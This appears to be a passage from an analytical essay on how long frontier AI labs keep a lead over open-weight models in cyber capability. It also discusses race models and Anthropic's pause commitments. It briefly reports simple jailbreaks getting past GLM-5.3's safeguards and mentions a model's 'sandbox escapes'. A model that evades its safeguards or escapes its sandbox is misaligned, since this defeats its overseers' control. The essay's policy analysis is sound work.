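This doesn't necessarily mean the lag had grown since the summer, because the two bodies used different tests. But some growth would be unsurprising, because GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before the jump in April, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

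### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 has the best claim to having caught up. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests, so its special training may have made it look stronger than it is overall.

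Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete exploits by itself. The headline in the trade press was more cautious: *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

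The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer simulated attacks with several stages, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but still behind the leading closed ones. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges from start to finish. Epoch AI's estimated gap of six to seven months also suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, at least seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

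GLM-5.3 has therefore probably come close to Mythos Preview at finding flaws and building exploits, but no open-weight model is known to have matched Mythos Preview at carrying out long attacks. The buffer for finding flaws and building exploits lasted nearly five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, which is slightly less than Stamos expected. The buffer for long attacks had lasted almost eight months by early December and had apparently not ended.

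The frontier has since advanced. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risks because two AI models had solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). Defenders now have to prepare for these abilities to spread too, while still patching the flaws earlier models found.

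### The attacks of autumn 2026

In early November, software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had patched over 1,000 in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws. The head of the NCSC nevertheless warned that attacks could soon increase sharply.

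Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined hacking software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software worked quickly and searched exhaustively, but it was easy to detect.

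The rise began just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing is weak evidence that the model caused it. The NCSC attributed the rise partly to the spread of the hacking software and mentioned open-weight models in general. It also said that the attackers used no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Glasswing was aimed at a different problem. Its partners were looking for unknown flaws in widely used software, while the NCSC's examples of what AI could find in minutes were a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. Patching an operating system doesn't help a company that has left a password where anyone can find it. The autumn attacks therefore don't show that Glasswing failed, but they aren't evidence that it worked either, since the attackers may have ignored unknown flaws because easier methods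 were enough.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in the early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A series of critical vulnerabilities in popular software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

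His comparison also has a weakness. When GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. They would not have had that time if attackers had got the model in April. A calm September could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start had helped.

Glasswing probably made important software safer, since Mozilla and others clearly fixed many real flaws. It helped everyone else less. It had reached about 200 organisations by June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals through a programme with three levels of access, but by then GLM-5.3 had been available to everyone for over a month.

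### Open-weight models for defenders and attackers

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for defence, instead of a few companies controlling them. Z.ai said it had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

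Open-weight models have other advantages for defenders. A company can run one on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its code or a list of its unfixed flaws to anyone else. The supplier can't withdraw the model or change it without warning. Open-weight models are also cheaper. For tasks that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and Opus 4.6 both always solved, AISI estimated a cost of $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. Lambert therefore sees open models as balancing attack and defence.

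Attackers get the same privacy and low prices. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Once the weights are public, nobody can do this for every copy, and users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent tests by the safety organisation SaferAI gave similar results for the previous model, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

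Closed models aren't completely secure either, since people illegally resell access to them. But a developer can cut off a reseller once it finds one, whereas it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

It is uncertain whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. David Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI in general to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. The figures from Glasswing also suggest this, since an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to check every flaw, patch it and deliver the fix.

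Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders a head start by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is about the average time it took to patch one serious open-source bug that Mythos Preview had found, so the delay can't have been long enough to patch many. A longer delay would have given defenders more time, but only until another developer released a similar model. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits.

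## Safety plans in which the leader slows down

An AI developer can also use its lead to stop and make its systems safer. That works only if no rival overtakes it in the meantime, so anything that shortens the lead makes the plan harder to carry out.

### Bostrom's worry about openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he considered the final stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier in those stages.

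A close race worried him because safety work can take time. Some safeguards may be impossible to design or install until the rest of the system is nearly finished. If that work took six months, a leader less than six months ahead would have to skip it or risk letting someone less careful go first. Safeguards can also reduce performance. A leader far ahead could run a safe AI that was a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and still stay ahead, at least for a while, but a leader with a rival close behind could not. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

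Bostrom worries about sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly information about capabilities. He thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good, because outsiders could help with the safety work and monitor the developer's plans. He calls his analysis preliminary, and its main step is the assumption that openness brings followers closer to the leader. If a leader has far more computing power than anyone else, publishing its methods may reduce its lead less than he feared.

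### A model of the race

Bostrom had already worked with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman on a mathematical version of this argument, which was published in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a catastrophe.

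The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. That is worth doing if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which is what the second team gets by losing. The leader can therefore prevent it only by taking no more care than this:

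**leader's safety = D / e** (or 1, if that is smaller)

A leader with an advantage of 0.2 over a team that hates it (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of catastrophe. With an advantage of 0.6, the chance falls to 40%. A lead makes the world safer in this model because the leader can trade it for safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows new calculations, based on their model's assumptions, of the risk of catastrophe for two teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 1.

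| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams take the most care when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a team that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners on safety. But the table also shows that when the teams are less hostile, seeing the rival's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, so more information isn't always worse.

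The model also supports Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness. When teams have no information and enmity is full, sharing research methods that halved the differences in capability between teams would raise the risk from 50% to 75%, but sharing a safety method that halved the capability a team must give up to be safe would cut it to zero.

Real developers can talk, observe one another's safeguards and make promises that depend on what others do, whereas the teams in the model choose once, at the same time. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger. It is more useful for identifying which changes raise or lower risk than for estimating the risk.

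### Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, now contains a promise that depends on the company's lead. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

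An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The wording of these commitments is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The last row below, which is not in Anthropic's list, covers the situation that the other three leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
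| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor can't show that it has contained the risk | None specific to this case | No |

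Bostrom was most worried about the situation in the last row. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its list doesn't cover, and in April it added that it remains free to do so, but it has not promised to pause in those cases.

Version 3.4 sets a high bar for a "highly capable" model. A model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles, AI research by AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If normal progress multiplied effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

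Anthropic may be near that bar. METR estimates that the company's internal models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and a doubling is within the margin of error. METR wasn't applying the policy's test, though, and Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking within weeks, so Anthropic could build a highly capable model and never be bound by the promise about its lead.

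The evidence would also be hard to collect. Laboratories keep their best models to themselves for months, as DeepMind did with Gopher, and American analysts misjudged by years when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The policy also doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant".

### Whether dropping the pause was right

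Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause or adopt extremely expensive safeguards. He also expects a long period in which developers can't show that their models are safe and nobody can show convincingly that they are dangerous. A company that stopped alone during that period might only appear to be raising a false alarm.

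In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise already had an exception. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In their description, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others did less, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards.

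Their first reaction was negative, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted a lot of attention, and keeping it would have shown the world that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends its decision to carry on won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The new version also requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally.

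Even with its escape clause, the old promise was probably worth more than this suggests, because Anthropic would have had to invoke the clause in public. But a promise that applies regardless of what competitors do is least credible when the race is closest, which is when people would most need to rely on it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that this strategy works best for a leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right,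 Anthropic is speeding up the field to gain influence, without improving safety enough to justify it.

### How long a leader can pause

The basic arithmetic is simple if rivals keep moving at the pace the leader used to set:

**lead after the pause = lead before the pause − length of the pause**

A leader three months ahead that stops for six months to finish Bostrom's safety work ends up three months behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

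The promise in Anthropic's policy covers less time than the company's whole lead, because it lapses when the lead stops being significant. If Anthropic were three months ahead and considered a lead under two months insignificant, the promise would cover a delay of one month.

A leader that pauses has only as much time as the lag of the nearest rival that doesn't stop. The best open-weight models are probably three to nine months behind, and a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Planning a pause around those figures would overestimate the time available, because the nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory. Suppose that laboratory is two months behind and the best open-weight developer is six. A leader that stops alone has two months, but if the closed laboratory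 agrees to stop too, both have six. Persuading one close competitor to join can therefore be worth more than months of extra lead.

However, rivals may not keep to their old pace. The table shows how long the follower takes to catch up once the leader stops, using the earlier simple model of catching up and its illustrative six-month lag.

| After the leader stops | Months until the follower draws level |
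|---|---|
| The follower keeps its old pace | 6.0 |
| It learns from the leader as before, with less and less left to copy | 8.3 |
| The same, but a leak closes half the gap on the first day | 4.9 |
| The same without a leak, but the follower does half as much research again | 6.1 |
| It can no longer learn anything from the leader | 12.0 |

A follower that trains on the leader's outputs might slow down a lot when new ones stop appearing. But if someone steals the weights of the leader's best model and has the chips to run it, the lead disappears at once. A leader that plans to pause therefore needs good security first. Anthropic gave better security as one of its main reasons for the November delay, along with better alignment (how well its models follow people's intentions and values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company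 was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, and that it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The effect of a pause also depends on whether the company pauses releases or training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to general releases, while Lotz and Nolan describe a delay in training. A company that only stops releasing models can keep improving them in private, so it gives up sales but not necessarily any of its lead. Distillers also get nothing new to copy. Delaying training uses up the lead, but it also delays the arrival of a more dangerous model.

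Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Even a company with a generous lead of a few months can't gain a year or two by itself.

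### Limits that several laboratories share

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a plan that doesn't need anyone to be ahead. On 22 November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to capability. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits could rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for laboratories to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

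A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training, and reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Under the proposal, laboratories would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

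Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on 4 December and raised two objections. First, each laboratory tests its models on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. Second, perplexity measures a model after its initial training but before the later stage in which developers reward it for good answers. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage laboratories to do more of the later training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

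Laboratories could solve the comparison problem by having an independent body keep a secret set of code and test every model on it. The second objection is more serious, because no choice of code would make perplexity measure what a model learns later. A workable limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of finished models, which are easier to game.

Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check compliance. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei had proposed this in September, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic has begun to do it. Amodei also wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate, partly because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult. He then wants those governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

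A shared limit can erase the leader's lead, because followers keep advancing while the leader waits. In the simple model, a follower six months behind would reach the limit six to eight months after the leader. If the safety milestone took a year, both would be waiting at the limit when it lifted, and they would start the next stage level. Bostrom feared this kind of close race, so the agreement would have to hold at the next limit as well. The leader also gives up the most by signing. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it may be less willing to do that repeatedly if its rivals use the time to catch up.

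Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow developers down without stopping them. A company that had trained a significantly more powerful model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. If a company trained such a model every three months and did no other useful research while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by about 67% to 100%. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using their older models. The 14-day version looks more like a trial of the procedure than a meaningful limit on speed.

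### Publishing safety research

A developer can publish its safety research whether or not it is leading. In Amodei's account of the race to the top, once Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, other companies can adopt them. Publishing avoids much of the problem with a pause, since a rival that overtakes the leader may at least be using the leader's safeguards.

Sharing a safeguard helps most when adopting it takes little money and barely affects the product. A rival in a close race has little reason to adopt a method that makes its product slower, even if the method is clearly described. The third commitment in Anthropic's policy has the same weakness, because it covers only safeguards that the company could adopt at a cost similar to its competitor's or lower. Bostrom also expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI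 research more than safety research. Some research is also hard to classify as one or the other. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also a better product.

### Scrutiny and the concentration of power

Secrecy protects a lead partly by making it hard for outsiders to check what the leader does with it. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, so readers had to trust METR's judgment. Under its policy, Anthropic addresses this problem by giving unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and, in some cases, to outside reviewers who must keep commercial secrets. This way, inspectors can check a promise to pause without the company publishing its methods, but the public still depends on who the inspectors are and what they are allowed to say.

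Full publication would let many more people look for faults. It would also make agreed limits easier to verify, because outsiders could see how each laboratory trained its models. For this reason, Bostrom recommends partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

The strongest argument for going further is that a company far enough ahead to pause safely might also be far enough ahead to impose its wishes on everyone else. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for being open. Someone who trusts no single company to lead might reasonably prefer a closer and riskier race.

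Openness wouldn't necessarily spread power evenly. If everyone has the methods, computing power counts for more, and most of that is in the United States. Bostrom thinks influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely, though some people may still prefer that to control by whichever laboratory makes the crucial discovery. He also describes how openness could help a small team win. If computing power were already plentiful and only one idea were missing, the team could add that idea to everyone else's published work.

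Having many powerful AI systems in different hands may not keep people safe. Developers who share code could all build in the same flaw. And if a future weapon is much cheaper to use than to defend against, each additional group that can build it makes a disaster more likely. Bostrom therefore sees advantages in having fewer actors who need to agree, though he recognises the danger of letting a few people decide for everyone.
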